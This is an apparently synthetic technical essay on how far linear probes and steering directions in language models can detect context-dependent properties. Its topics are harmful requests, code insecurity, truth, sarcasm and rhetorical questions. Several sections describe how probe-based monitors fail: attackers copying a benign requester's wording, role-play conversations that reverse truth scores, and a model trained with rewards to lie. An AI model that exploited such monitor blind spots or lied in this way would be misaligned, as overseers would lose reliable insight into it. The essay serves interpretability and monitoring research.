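| Risk without any of these ($\beta_j$) | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The right weights for the three weaknesses are (1, 1, 0) if the thief is the only threat, (−1, 0, 0) if the employee is, and (0, 0, 1) if the stranger is. If the thief and the employee are both threats, the weights are (0, 1, 0) and the constant is 1. The program is then insecure whether or not it keeps logs, because the thief can exploit logs and the employee can escape detection without them.

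The right direction over the weaknesses is therefore itself a function of the threat model:

$$w_i(c) = \sum_j M_{ij} c_j.$$

No fixed set of weights for the weaknesses can replace $w(c)$, because logging needs a positive weight under one threat and a negative weight under another. But a detector reads activations, and if these also contain the threats and the products $a_i c_j$, the fixed weights $M_{ij}$ and $\beta_j$ give the right score under every threat model. So a direction in the space of weaknesses that changes with the context can correspond to a fixed direction in activation space. The case is even simpler if the model computes $r$ itself and writes it along one direction.

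A model may not need a separate dimension for every product of a weakness and a threat. A thousand weaknesses and a hundred threats have 100,000 products, which is more than the number of dimensions in a typical residual stream, but a much more compact encoding can be enough. Suppose a table records with a yes or a no whether each weakness matters under each threat. Every weakness and every threat can be given a vector so that the inner product of the two is positive for a yes and negative for a no. The smallest number of dimensions that allows this is the table's sign rank. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) cites a theorem that if each weakness matters under at most $k$ threats, the sign rank is at most $2k + 1$, however many weaknesses and threats there are. For example, seven dimensions are enough when $k = 3$.

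To see why, assign each threat $j$ a different number $t_j$. For each weakness, take the polynomial

$$p(t) = \varepsilon - \prod_j (t - t_j)^2,$$

where the product runs over the $k$ threats under which the weakness matters. At those threats, $p$ equals the small positive number $\varepsilon$. At all other threats it is negative, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The polynomial has $2k + 1$ coefficients, and its value at $t$ is the inner product of these coefficients with the vector $(1, t, t^2, \dots, t^{2k})$.

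This construction is fragile because the margin between correct and wrong answers can be tiny. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) notes that sign rank requires no margin and therefore underestimates the dimensions needed in practice. If the encoding has to cover every possible choice of $k$ threats with a fixed margin, the minimum dimension grows with the number of threats. However, the lower bound in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* grows only with the logarithm of that number, so lack of space isn't an obvious obstacle. The inner product between a weakness vector and a threat vector is a sum of products, and a fixed direction can read it only after the model has computed it.

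Steering depends on context in a similar way. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* calculated, for 50 concepts, the small change to an activation that would most promote words related to the concept. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were almost at right angles. They became more alike in later layers, but a direction taken from another context still had at most 40% of the alignment of the best local one. Ordinary probes in the same experiments detected the concepts accurately, and the steering results don't show that detecting a concept also needs a new direction in each context.

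### When the context is missing

If the input doesn't contain the context, no readout can recover it. Suppose that many users send exactly the same request, such as the question about how a malicious program avoids antivirus software, and that a share $p$ of these requests is harmful. Any readout gives these identical requests the same score, so the detector treats them all alike. If it flags them all, its accuracy is $p$. If it flags none, its accuracy is $1 - p$. Flagging a random share $q$ of them gives

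$$qp + (1 - q)(1 - p),$$

which is a weighted average of the two. No readout can therefore be more accurate than $\max(p, 1 - p)$. The proof doesn't assume that the readout is linear, so a larger or more flexible probe wouldn't help.

Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is. If 10% of requests come from attackers, a detector that flags nothing is 90% accurate but catches none of them. On average, any detector here flags the same share of harmful requests as of harmless ones. Knowing $p$ can help decide whether to answer everyone or no one, but it doesn't help tell the users apart.

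For a dataset with several groups of identical inputs, the highest possible accuracy is the average of $\max(p, 1 - p)$ over the groups, weighted by their size. If 30% of the inputs lack the deciding context and half of those are harmful, a detector can be at most 85% accurate, even if it makes no mistakes on the rest.

The same limit applies when the context comes after the token the detector reads. It also applies when attackers copy an incident responder's request word for word, including the stated purpose. In that case, $p$ is the share of attackers among the people who send that text.

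Inputs in real datasets are rarely identical, and a probe can exceed the limit if small differences between them correlate with the missing context. For example, two functions might divide by an unchecked argument in the same way but come from projects with different naming conventions, only one of which validates arguments in the calling code. A probe that has learned the naming conventions will do well until it is tested on a project that uses the same conventions but handles validation differently. Such clues could partly explain high scores on the functions that Risse and colleagues studied.

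As Risse and colleagues propose, a system can also report the condition under which a function is vulnerable, rather than give a single verdict. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes a system that lists several potential vulnerabilities for a function, each with its cause and condition. The truth of such a conditional finding depends only on the code, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

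### Why ranking can succeed where a threshold fails

Even when all the necessary context is in the input, a readout can rank matched pairs well and still be a poor detector. A simple model shows how. Suppose that the two texts in pair $i$ have the scores

$$s_i^+ = t_i + d + e_i^+, \qquad s_i^- = t_i + e_i^-.$$

Both members of the pair share the term $t_i$, which reflects their topic, such as network code or image processing. The property adds the shift $d$ to the score, and the terms $e_i^+$ and $e_i^-$ are noise. Let $t_i$ and the noise terms be independent and normally distributed with mean zero, with variance $\sigma_t^2$ for $t_i$ across pairs and $\sigma_e^2$ for each noise term.

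Within a pair, the topic cancels:

$$s_i^+ - s_i^- = d + e_i^+ - e_i^-.$$

This difference has mean $d$ and variance $2\sigma_e^2$. The chance that it is positive is

$$\text{pair ranking} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\sigma_e^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

For AUROC, the positive and the negative usually come from different pairs $i$ and $j$. Their difference is

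$$s_i^+ - s_j^- = d + (t_i - t_j) + e_i^+ - e_j^-.$$

It also has mean $d$, but the topics no longer cancel and its variance is $2\sigma_t^2 + 2\sigma_e^2$. With many pairs,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2)}}\right).$$

AUROC and pair ranking are equal if topic has no effect on the score. As $\sigma_t^2$ grows, AUROC falls towards 0.5 while pair ranking stays the same.

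Dividing one formula by the other removes $d$. If $z_P$ and $z_A$ are the values at which $\Phi$ equals the pair ranking and the AUROC, then

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_e^2} = \left(\frac{z_P}{z_A}\right)^2 - 1.$$

For example, a pair ranking of 0.875 and an AUROC of 0.648 give a $z_P$ of about 1.150 and a $z_A$ of about 0.380. Topic would then account for about 8.2 times as much variance as noise. The pair ranking and AUROC are close to those that Melo and colleagues report for vulnerable code, but theirs come from two different readouts and so don't measure this ratio.

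A detector with these scores would be almost useless. If half of the texts have the property, the best single threshold classifies about 61% of all the texts correctly. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the texts with the property would also flag about 87% of those without it.

In the model, the property adds the same $d$ to every text that has it, so the activations don't need to encode a comparison between two texts. Comparing two texts on the same topic makes $d$ visible by cancelling the topic term $t_i$. A detector could get the same benefit by estimating $t_i$ and subtracting it. If the activation also contains the topic term along other directions, a different fixed direction can do this, just as the weights (1, −1) cancelled text length in the earlier example. The AUROC would then rise to match the pair ranking. *Flexible combination of multiple diagnostic biomarkers to improve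 diagnostic accuracy* handles a similar problem in medicine by replacing one cut-off for all patients with a cut-off that depends on the patient's characteristics.

Subtracting the topic doesn't help if the context reverses the effect of the property, as it does with logging. Suppose that the shift is $-d$ instead of $d$ in a share $q$ of the pairs, and let $R$ be the pair ranking without any reversals. Pair ranking then becomes

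$$(1 - q)R + q(1 - R).$$

With $R = 0.875$, reversals in a fifth of the pairs reduce it to 0.725, and reversals in half to 0.5.

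## What happens to truth directions when the context changes

Truth is the most studied candidate for a linear direction, and like insecurity it can depend on context. For example, "the children are wet" is true of some pictures and false of others. Experiments on truth can therefore show whether a direction found in one context still represents the same thing in another.

Early work on truth directions used isolated statements. Marks and Tegmark found that mean-difference directions often transferred between topics, such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how much of this transfer could come from wording alone. A classifier given only the words, trained on statements about cities and their negations, performed at chance on negated statements about Spanish. The directions were 96% accurate on those Spanish statements in a 13-billion-parameter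 Llama 2 model and 99% accurate in a 70-billion-parameter one.

Some transfers failed. A direction trained on statements that one number is larger than another was only 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, and 55% in the larger model. The word classifier scored 0%. This is probably because starting with a big number usually makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for medical questions, where negation and a change of data source made truth probes fail but a change of register mostly did not.

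*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect context to matter. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict text better if it tracks whether the text so far has been true. In the paper's one-layer model, this pattern is enough to produce a linear truth direction. The paper also shows how such a model becomes more confident in what it has learned when the context is truthful. If large models learn truth in the same way, the direction partly records how reliable the preceding text seems.

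### Relevant and irrelevant premises

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a truth probe's output changes when other statements come first. In one example, the question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. Two premises follow, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during its winter. The last line is the hypothesis that one of the two answers is correct. The premises support the hypothesis if it gives December as the answer and contradict it if it gives June.

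Schouten and colleagues trained some probes on items without premises and others on items with premises. These are the average probabilities that logistic probes in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to hypotheses.

| Before the hypothesis | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting premises, described as correct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Supporting premises, described as incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
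| No premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicting premises, described as incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contradicting premises, described as correct | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The probe in the middle column was trained without premises, but premises still moved its output the right way. The model must therefore represent at least part of their effect along a direction that already tracks the truth of isolated statements, as the four conditions for a fixed direction require.

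The probability a probe assigns to a statement should change when a relevant premise is added. If a description says that four children are playing in water, the children in the picture are more likely to be wet, and a probe whose output stayed the same would be less accurate. An unrelated premise gives no such information, so the probability should not change. Similarly, a security score for a debug endpoint should change if the prompt adds that the server is public, but not if it adds a copyright notice.

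To measure this error, Schouten and colleagues divided the change caused by an irrelevant premise by the change caused by the relevant one. For example, if the relevant premise raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.78 and an unrelated one lowers it from 0.50 to 0.36, the error is 0.14/0.28, or 0.5. For the probe trained without premises, the average error was 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 for premises made of random characters, so irrelevant text moved the output about as far as relevant text did. Training with premises reduced the errors to 0.58 and 0.52.

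The error counts increases and decreases alike. Irrelevant premises may raise the scores of some hypotheses and lower those of others, and these changes would cancel out in the table's averages, leaving them looking sensible. They would still affect a detector that judges one text at a time.

Two further scores compare the probe with two ways a model could handle premises that the prompt describes as incorrect. The model could take the description at face value, so that a denied premise no longer supports the hypothesis. Or it could rely on its own knowledge that New York is in the northern hemisphere and give the hypothesis the same probability whether the prompt affirms or denies that premise. The probe trained without premises was much closer to the first pattern, with an error of 0.21, compared with 1.36 for the second. In OLMo, another 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning moved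 the later layers further towards taking statements at face value. A detector that used such a direction would tend to treat stated context as true even when it is false.

Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the direction. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, they moved the activations of an affirmed premise towards the false end of the direction without changing the text. The probability of supported hypotheses fell and that of contradicted hypotheses rose, by at most about ten percentage points. A premise's position along the direction therefore affects where the model places later statements, but the modest effect suggests that other mechanisms matter too. Logistic directions had less effect than mean-difference directions, which fits the earlier point that the best vector for reading a feature may not be the best one for changing it.

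### How far the truth vector turns

Schouten and colleagues kept the direction fixed and tracked the score, whereas Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far the direction turns. For each statement, they wrote four prompts that told the model to support or refute it, with or without a relevant passage, such as a fact-check, film synopsis or legal bill. They computed a truth vector for each statement by subtracting the activation just before the false completion from the activation just before the true one. They then measured the angle $\theta$ between the vectors with and without the passage.

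If the vector from false to true keeps its length but turns by $\theta$, its projection onto the original direction is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. A turn of 60 degrees halves the separation between true and false along the original direction, a turn of 90 degrees removes it, and a larger turn reverses it.

In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers and closer in direction in the middle layers. For Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, the angle began to fall around layer 9, was smallest near layer 15, and then stayed level or rose again, depending on the dataset. The right angles in the early layers mean little, because probes there are usually poor at detecting truth, but the angle did not reach zero in any layer.

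Passages that conflicted with the model's stored knowledge had the largest effect. Adarsh and colleagues used a dataset that pairs the same claims with passages that either agree with or contradict what a model has probably learned in training. Contradicting passages consistently produced larger angles, and in Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 the angles grew in the later layers. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that signals from memory and from the passage are still competing in those layers.

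Any added text might turn the vector, so the researchers compared the passages with five kinds of irrelevant text, from random characters to unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. In the final layer of Llama, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did, while agreeing passages turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more. The effect of the conflict was therefore not just due to a longer prompt. On the legal datasets, however, irrelevant text turned Llama's vectors at least as far as relevant text did.

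These angles measure how a passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it. They are limited evidence that the vectors concern truth, because swapping every "true" label with "false" would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. Separate checks give better evidence. Mean-difference probes classified statements with reasonable accuracy, and steering along these directions switched almost all answers in three of the four models.

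A fixed detector may still work even if the vectors of individual statements rotate. Quirks of single statements can cancel in an average, so the average direction may rotate less. Adarsh and colleagues cite Bao and colleagues (2025), who found that probes trained on isolated facts also worked on questions about a supplied passage.

### Conversations that reverse the score

Lampinen and colleagues, who worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, report the clearest failures. They wrote yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the factual answer and half with "no". They added each question to the end of a conversation, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and used a logistic probe to score the activation at that last word. Their main measure, the margin, is the factual answer's score minus the nonfactual answer's score, summed over all questions. It is positive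 if factual answers score higher on average.

In the first conversation, a user started a game of "opposite day" by asking for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples followed. After this conversation, a probe trained on questions with no preceding conversation scored nonfactual answers higher than factual ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, so the "factuality" probe might have been tracking the answer that the context called for.

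To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, labelling both by the facts. They then replayed two longer conversations. One is a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious, and in the other the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

| Conversation | Questions | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Margin after |
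|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | General facts | 99% | 95% | roughly unchanged |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 86% | 36% | reversed |
| Chakras | General facts | 99% | 95% | roughly unchanged |
| Chakras | Chakras | 78% | 0% | reversed |

After the first conversation, the new probe still ranked the answers to "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" correctly. But for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", it now tended to give the higher score to the answer that Lampinen and colleagues had labelled nonfactual. People could dispute that label, since whether a language model has experiences is a philosophical question. The chakras conversation, where the labels are harder to dispute, produced the same reversal.

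Reading false claims is not enough to reverse the scores, and the role the model has been playing seems to matter more. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the reversal also appeared when Lampinen and colleagues had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The scores hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

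The reversal appeared in every layer where the probe could reliably read factuality, starting about a third of the way through the model. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little change. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so Lampinen and colleagues could not test it further.

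Steering was also unreliable. The steering test used a direction read just before the answer. In an empty context, pushing along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made "yes" less likely on chakra questions, while its effect on the consciousness questions stayed much the same. The study covers only a few conversations, so it shows that reversals can happen but not how common they are in ordinary use.

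### Two readings of a reversed score

The model's judgement may have changed while the direction still tracks it correctly. Or the direction may have stopped tracking truth and now track something else, such as the answer that suits the role. In either case, a monitor that relies on the direction would give wrong results in a long conversation. The remedy differs, because in the second case another direction may still separate true answers from false ones.

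Lampinen and colleagues' results don't settle whether Gemma's knowledge changed or it was playing a role. The general questions kept their scores, so the direction had not broken down altogether. Gemma's answers changed along with the scores, which fits both explanations. The argument between two copies of the model favours role-play, because it would be odd for the model's knowledge to change with every speaker. Lampinen and colleagues also prefer that explanation. When they added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the model criticises its earlier answers, the margin recovered substantially, though it stayed below zero.

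Negation is a common check, but it can't distinguish a direction that tracks what a model treats as true from one that tracks the answer the context calls for. *Social Priors* (2026) applies a truth direction from the original Qwen3-32B to versions fine-tuned on four different descriptions of the world. If the direction still tracks what a version treats as true, negating a claim the version accepts should lower the score, and negating one it rejects should raise it. A direction that had turned into noise would fail this test, but one that tracked the expected answer would pass, since negating a claim also reverses the expected answer.

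A probe can distinguish the truth from the expected answer if it is trained on contexts where the two differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) does this with a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit always equals the expected answer, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either.

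On rival trials, the expected answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the expected answer add up to 1. A truth probe with an AUROC close to 0 therefore has an AUROC close to 1 for the expected answer, and its low score doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial in the test. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore still linearly readable, but the first probe had learned a direction that didn't track it in the new context.

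The true bit equals the expected answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival. As in the logging example, no weighted sum of the expected answer and the speaker's role can compute the bit, so the activation must contain something more for the second probe to read. This extra information may only be a copy of the bit, which the prompt states outright. None of the models that Jayabahu tested lied reliably when they had to infer the bit. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the mixture of contexts may not account for the whole improvement.

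Whether a probe reverses can also depend on the layer. In the models where the ally-trained probe reversed at the final layer, it had ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) found a similar pattern with prompts that tell a model to be honest or to lie. In the early-middle layers, some probes trained on honest prompts were about 90% accurate on lying prompts. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes dropped, to as low as 10%, and the honest and lying directions were nearly opposite. Reading an earlier layer might therefore avoid some reversals, but it would not have helped with Lampinen and colleagues' conversations.

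One case closer to ordinary conversation also supports the second reading. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions were correct, then kept it fixed while a user argued for a plausible wrong answer. The probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.848 to 0.649. Tran also asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true" as a score. The AUROC of that score barely changed, from 0.852 to 0.862, so the model still had information about which answers were correct that the probe no longer picked up as well.

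The probe's output seemed to track whichever answer the model kept. When the user only repeated the question and the model repeated a wrong answer, the output rose by 0.32 on average. But on questions left out of the probe's training, this pattern held clearly in only two of the six models Tran tested.

Training a separate probe in each context again makes it unclear whether the probe detects truth or the model's output. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained probes to predict a model's "True" or "False" output under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts, and succeeded in all three conditions. They interpret this as evidence that the factual signal survives. But under the deceptive prompt, Llama 3.1 8B was only 10% accurate on simple affirmative statements. Because its output was nearly always the reverse of the truth,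 a probe that predicts the output is almost the same as a truth probe with its sign changed.

Retraining can create a reversal that a fixed probe doesn't show. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 15 versions of the game's instructions and trained a probe on ally trials from one version. On rival trials from the other 14, its AUROC for the true bit was between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes retrained on each version's ally trials scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. For one version, the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the retrained one 0.080, although both were perfect on ally trials.

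The same experiment on role-play would need one probe trained across many conversations in which the model's role calls for false answers, then tested on conversations and topics left out of training. If the new probe ranked the facts correctly where the old one reversed, that would show that the old direction had stopped representing truth. If the new probe failed, the model's judgement could have changed, or the model could encode the facts differently in each conversation. Lampinen and colleagues partly did this by including opposite day in their training data. Their probe still reversed on the two longer conversations, so learning to separate truth from the expected answer in one kind of context did not carry over to another.

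## Sarcasm and rhetorical questions as test cases

Sarcasm depends on context, much as harm does. The same sentence can be praise in one conversation and an insult in another, depending on the speaker, the situation and what the listeners already know. But sarcastic speakers aren't trying to get past a detector, so if a fixed direction fails on sarcasm, adversarial wording can't be the reason.

### One sentence in two situations

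*(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 50 ironic scenarios, each with a literal version. In one ironic scenario, a new student has done badly in her entrance exam, and a teacher tells the principal, "This one is really sharp." The teacher means that the student isn't very clever. If she had done brilliantly, the same sentence would be sincere.

Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, turn this into a rule. They score both the literal meaning of a remark and the evaluation people would normally expect in that situation from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The remark is sarcastic if the signs differ. Suppose "really sharp" has a literal value of 0.8. It would be sarcastic after a failed exam with an expected value of −0.6, and sincere after an excellent result with an expected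 value of 0.7.

| Remark | Exam result | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Really sharp" | poor | sarcastic |
| "Really sharp" | excellent | sincere |
| "Not very bright" | poor | sincere |
| "Not very bright" | excellent | sarcastic |

This table has the same structure as the logging example, so no weighted sum of the two signs gives the right label in all four rows. But sarcasm usually takes the form in the first row. If the last row never occurs in a dataset, a weighted sum that subtracts the situation's value from the remark's value labels the other three rows correctly. If every remark in the dataset is positive, a probe can ignore the remark and measure only how bad the situation is.

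The rule also leaves out what the speaker knows and intends. A teacher who has confused two students might sincerely call the weaker one sharp. Inoshita and Mizuno therefore add a separate score for the speaker's intention before they classify a remark.

A linear probe may be unable to detect what a speaker means if the model doesn't represent it. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model, to choose the teacher's meaning from four options, and it gave "The student is smart" a probability of 0.99. Across 25 ironic test scenarios, it gave the correct meaning an average probability of 0.48, compared with 0.95 across 25 literal ones. When they asked it whether the speaker was being ironic, the average probability of irony was 0.88 in the ironic scenarios and 0.45 in the literal ones. The model could therefore partly distinguish ironic scenarios from literal ones,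 although it often chose the wrong meaning.

### What the author meant and what readers perceived

A remark can be called sarcastic because its author meant it that way or because readers took it that way. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets that they had posted, and for an explanation of why the sarcastic one was sarcastic. One user had thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The user explained that the writer had accused them, in front of the audience, of lying, which a stranger reading the tweet would not know.

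For the 459 tweets in the test set, Oprea and Magdy also collected the majority judgment of three readers.

| | Readers perceived sarcasm | Readers perceived no sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Author intended sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author intended no sarcasm | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they considered sarcastic were sincere. They also disagreed with each other, with pairwise agreement of 0.36 to 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

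The choice of label determines what a probe learns. Training on the authors' labels raises the scores of the 26 missed tweets and lowers those of the 50 misread tweets, while training on the readers' labels does the opposite. A probe that reproduced the readers' labels perfectly would have an F1 of only 0.62 on the authors' labels. The authors' labels are also harder to predict, because they can depend on facts missing from the tweet, such as what happened at the book signing. The readers had only the text, so a probe could in principle find everything they relied on.

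Automatic detectors did much worse than the readers. The best of seven neural networks from that period had an F1 of 0.364 on the authors' labels, while calling all 459 tweets sarcastic would give 0.32. The same network reached 0.874 on an older dataset that used hashtags such as #sarcasm as labels.

Authors' sarcasm hashtags don't match readers' judgments well either. In another older dataset, annotators who couldn't see the hashtags judged 58% of the tagged tweets non-sarcastic. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) reports that an author's earlier tweets help predict intended sarcasm but not what outsiders perceive.

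These comparisons involve different texts as well as different labels. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, collected both kinds of label for the same 7,040 remarks. Participants read about a situation, such as receiving a watering can from a friend when they own no plants, and typed a reply. They then rated how sarcastic their own replies were, and four to six other people rated each reply. Jang and Frassinelli fine-tuned three language models on each set of labels. F1 was 0.65–0.68 with the writers' own labels and 0.69–0.73 with the readers' labels. Part of this gap may be noise, since each writer's label came from only one person.

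Their models transferred badly to other sarcasm datasets. F1 was between 0.34 and 0.59, and random guessing would score about 0.5. Each dataset seems to have had its own cues: posts from debate forums contained more angry words and swearing, while the typed replies contained more words of agreement and exclamations such as "oh my god". Fine-tuning changes the whole model, so these results show how much the datasets differ but not whether a frozen model has a direction for sarcasm.

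### A direct test on identical sentences

There is little direct evidence on whether a fixed direction can track sarcasm. The closest test comes from *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a project to control a robot's facial expressions. It computed a direction for valence, meaning how positive or negative something is, from the vectors that a model uses to produce words. The direction is the average vector for 50 very positive words minus the average for 50 very negative ones. The calculation used no examples of sarcasm.

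They then wrote 200 triplets. Each item in a triplet starts with a sentence describing a situation and ends with a quotation. One item puts a positive quotation after a bad situation, which makes it sarcastic. Another puts the same quotation after a good situation, which makes it sincere. The third puts an openly negative quotation after the bad situation.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the sarcastic version scored 0.19 lower than the sincere one at the final token, on a scale from −1 to 1, and 0.22 lower at the most important positive word in the quotation, such as "well". In Llama 3.2 3B, the differences were 0.20 and 0.16. The quotations were identical, so the difference must come from the situation described before them. A fixed direction can therefore give the same words different scores in different contexts.

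However, the direction doesn't represent sarcasm, because it rarely separates sarcastic praise from a plain complaint. The two scored within 0.15 of each other in 81.5% of the triplets. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the negative meaning of the sarcastic remark. A simpler explanation is that a bad situation lowers the valence of everything that follows. Adding sincere praise of something unrelated after the same bad situation could test this. If the score tracks what the speaker means, it should stay high when the student fails her exam and the teacher then praises the school's new library.

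### Probes for rhetorical questions

The evidence is stronger for rhetorical questions, which people ask to make a point rather than to get an answer. "Who would ever agree with this?" can be a criticism or a real request for names. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two datasets of questions. One has 4,997 questions from Twitter, 2,332 of them rhetorical, each shown with the tweet before it. The other has 971 questions from Reddit, 609 of them rhetorical, each shown within its paragraph.

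The main models were Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Yao and colleagues tested every layer, using either the last token or the average over all tokens. They reduced each activation to the 64 dimensions along which the activations in that dataset vary most. They used the reduced activations to compute the mean-difference direction and to train two linear probes, a logistic probe and a support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin.

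In early layers, mean-difference directions had an AUROC of 0.60–0.65, and averaging over tokens worked about as well as using the last token. In deeper layers, the last token was better and more stable, with an AUROC of about 0.8. The trained probes reached 0.85–0.90 on Twitter and 0.80–0.85 on Reddit. When Yao and colleagues applied each direction to the other dataset, AUROC fell only to 0.7–0.8.

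A Twitter direction and a Reddit direction ranked the same questions quite differently, which weakens this apparent evidence for a shared direction. The table compares this difference with the disagreement between methods trained on the same data. Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and the cosine is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Directions compared | Cosine | Rank correlation | Shared items in top 20% | Shared items in bottom 20% |
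|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two trained probes, same data | near 1 | near 1 | nearly all | nearly all |
| Mean difference and trained probe, same data | mostly below 0.7 | 0.6–0.8 | about 40% | about 67% |
| Same method, different datasets | 0.2–0.4 | often 0.5 or lower in deep layers | often under 33% | about 50% |
| Unrelated directions | near 0 | near 0 | 20% | 20% |

AUROC can stay high while the rankings disagree because it ignores the order within each class. Suppose that two probes have AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75, and that their scores have nothing in common except the effect of the label. If the two classes are equally common and each score is the label's effect $d$ plus independent normal noise with variance 1, the correlation between the scores is

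$$\frac{d_1 d_2/4}{\sqrt{(1 + d_1^2/4)(1 + d_2^2/4)}} \approx 0.25,$$

with $d_1 \approx 1.47$ and $d_2 \approx 0.95$. The correlations that Yao and colleagues found were often higher than this, so the probes probably share more than the label.

The Twitter and Reddit scores could still share a rhetorical direction. If the Twitter score is $r + t$ and the Reddit score is $r + l$, where $r$ is a common rhetorical signal and $t$ and $l$ are unrelated cues from each dataset, the scores have a correlation of 0.5 when all three terms have equal variance. The results would also fit several signals that partly overlap but have no component common to all of them. Yao and colleagues conclude that models don't encode rhetorical questions along a single direction. Their evidence shows that training on one dataset doesn't isolate such a direction, but a probe trained on both datasets might still find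 one. Testing that probe on a third dataset would help decide between these explanations.

Some of the disagreement may also come from noise or from the method. The Reddit probes had only 384 training examples, and changing the method alone changed the top of the ranking a lot. The annotators of the two datasets followed different protocols, so the labels may not mean quite the same thing.

The highest-scoring passages suggest what the directions detect. Yao and colleagues ranked the Reddit questions by the Reddit and Twitter mean-difference directions at layer 48 of Qwen3-32B. The top passage on the Reddit direction uses a series of questions to argue that humans overrate themselves. It ranked 15th on the Twitter direction, but the second and third passages on the Reddit direction ranked 108th and 240th on the Twitter direction. The top passage on the Twitter direction is legal advice that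 ends with a joke phrased as a question, and it ranked 230th on the Reddit direction. The second passage on the Twitter direction contains real requests for information and is labeled informational.

The top-scoring 1% of passages averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the Reddit direction depends more on extended argument. But the average Reddit passage has 58.5 tokens, so the top-scoring passages were unusually long for both directions. Length may therefore also explain part of the transfer between datasets.

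Steering suggests that the directions capture more than length. Yao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write a short follow-up question to each of 400 Twitter contexts while they added the Twitter mean-difference direction to its activations. GPT-5.1 rated how rhetorical the questions were from 1 to 10. The ratings mostly rose with steering strength, reaching about 7 in several layers.

### Which lessons apply to harm

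The difference between intended and perceived sarcasm also applies to harmful requests. Annotators who see only a request can't label what the user intends, so a probe trained on their labels learns which requests look harmful. It might flag the incident responder's question about malware and miss an attacker who writes politely. Risse and colleagues found that labels for insecure code can also record something other than the property of interest.

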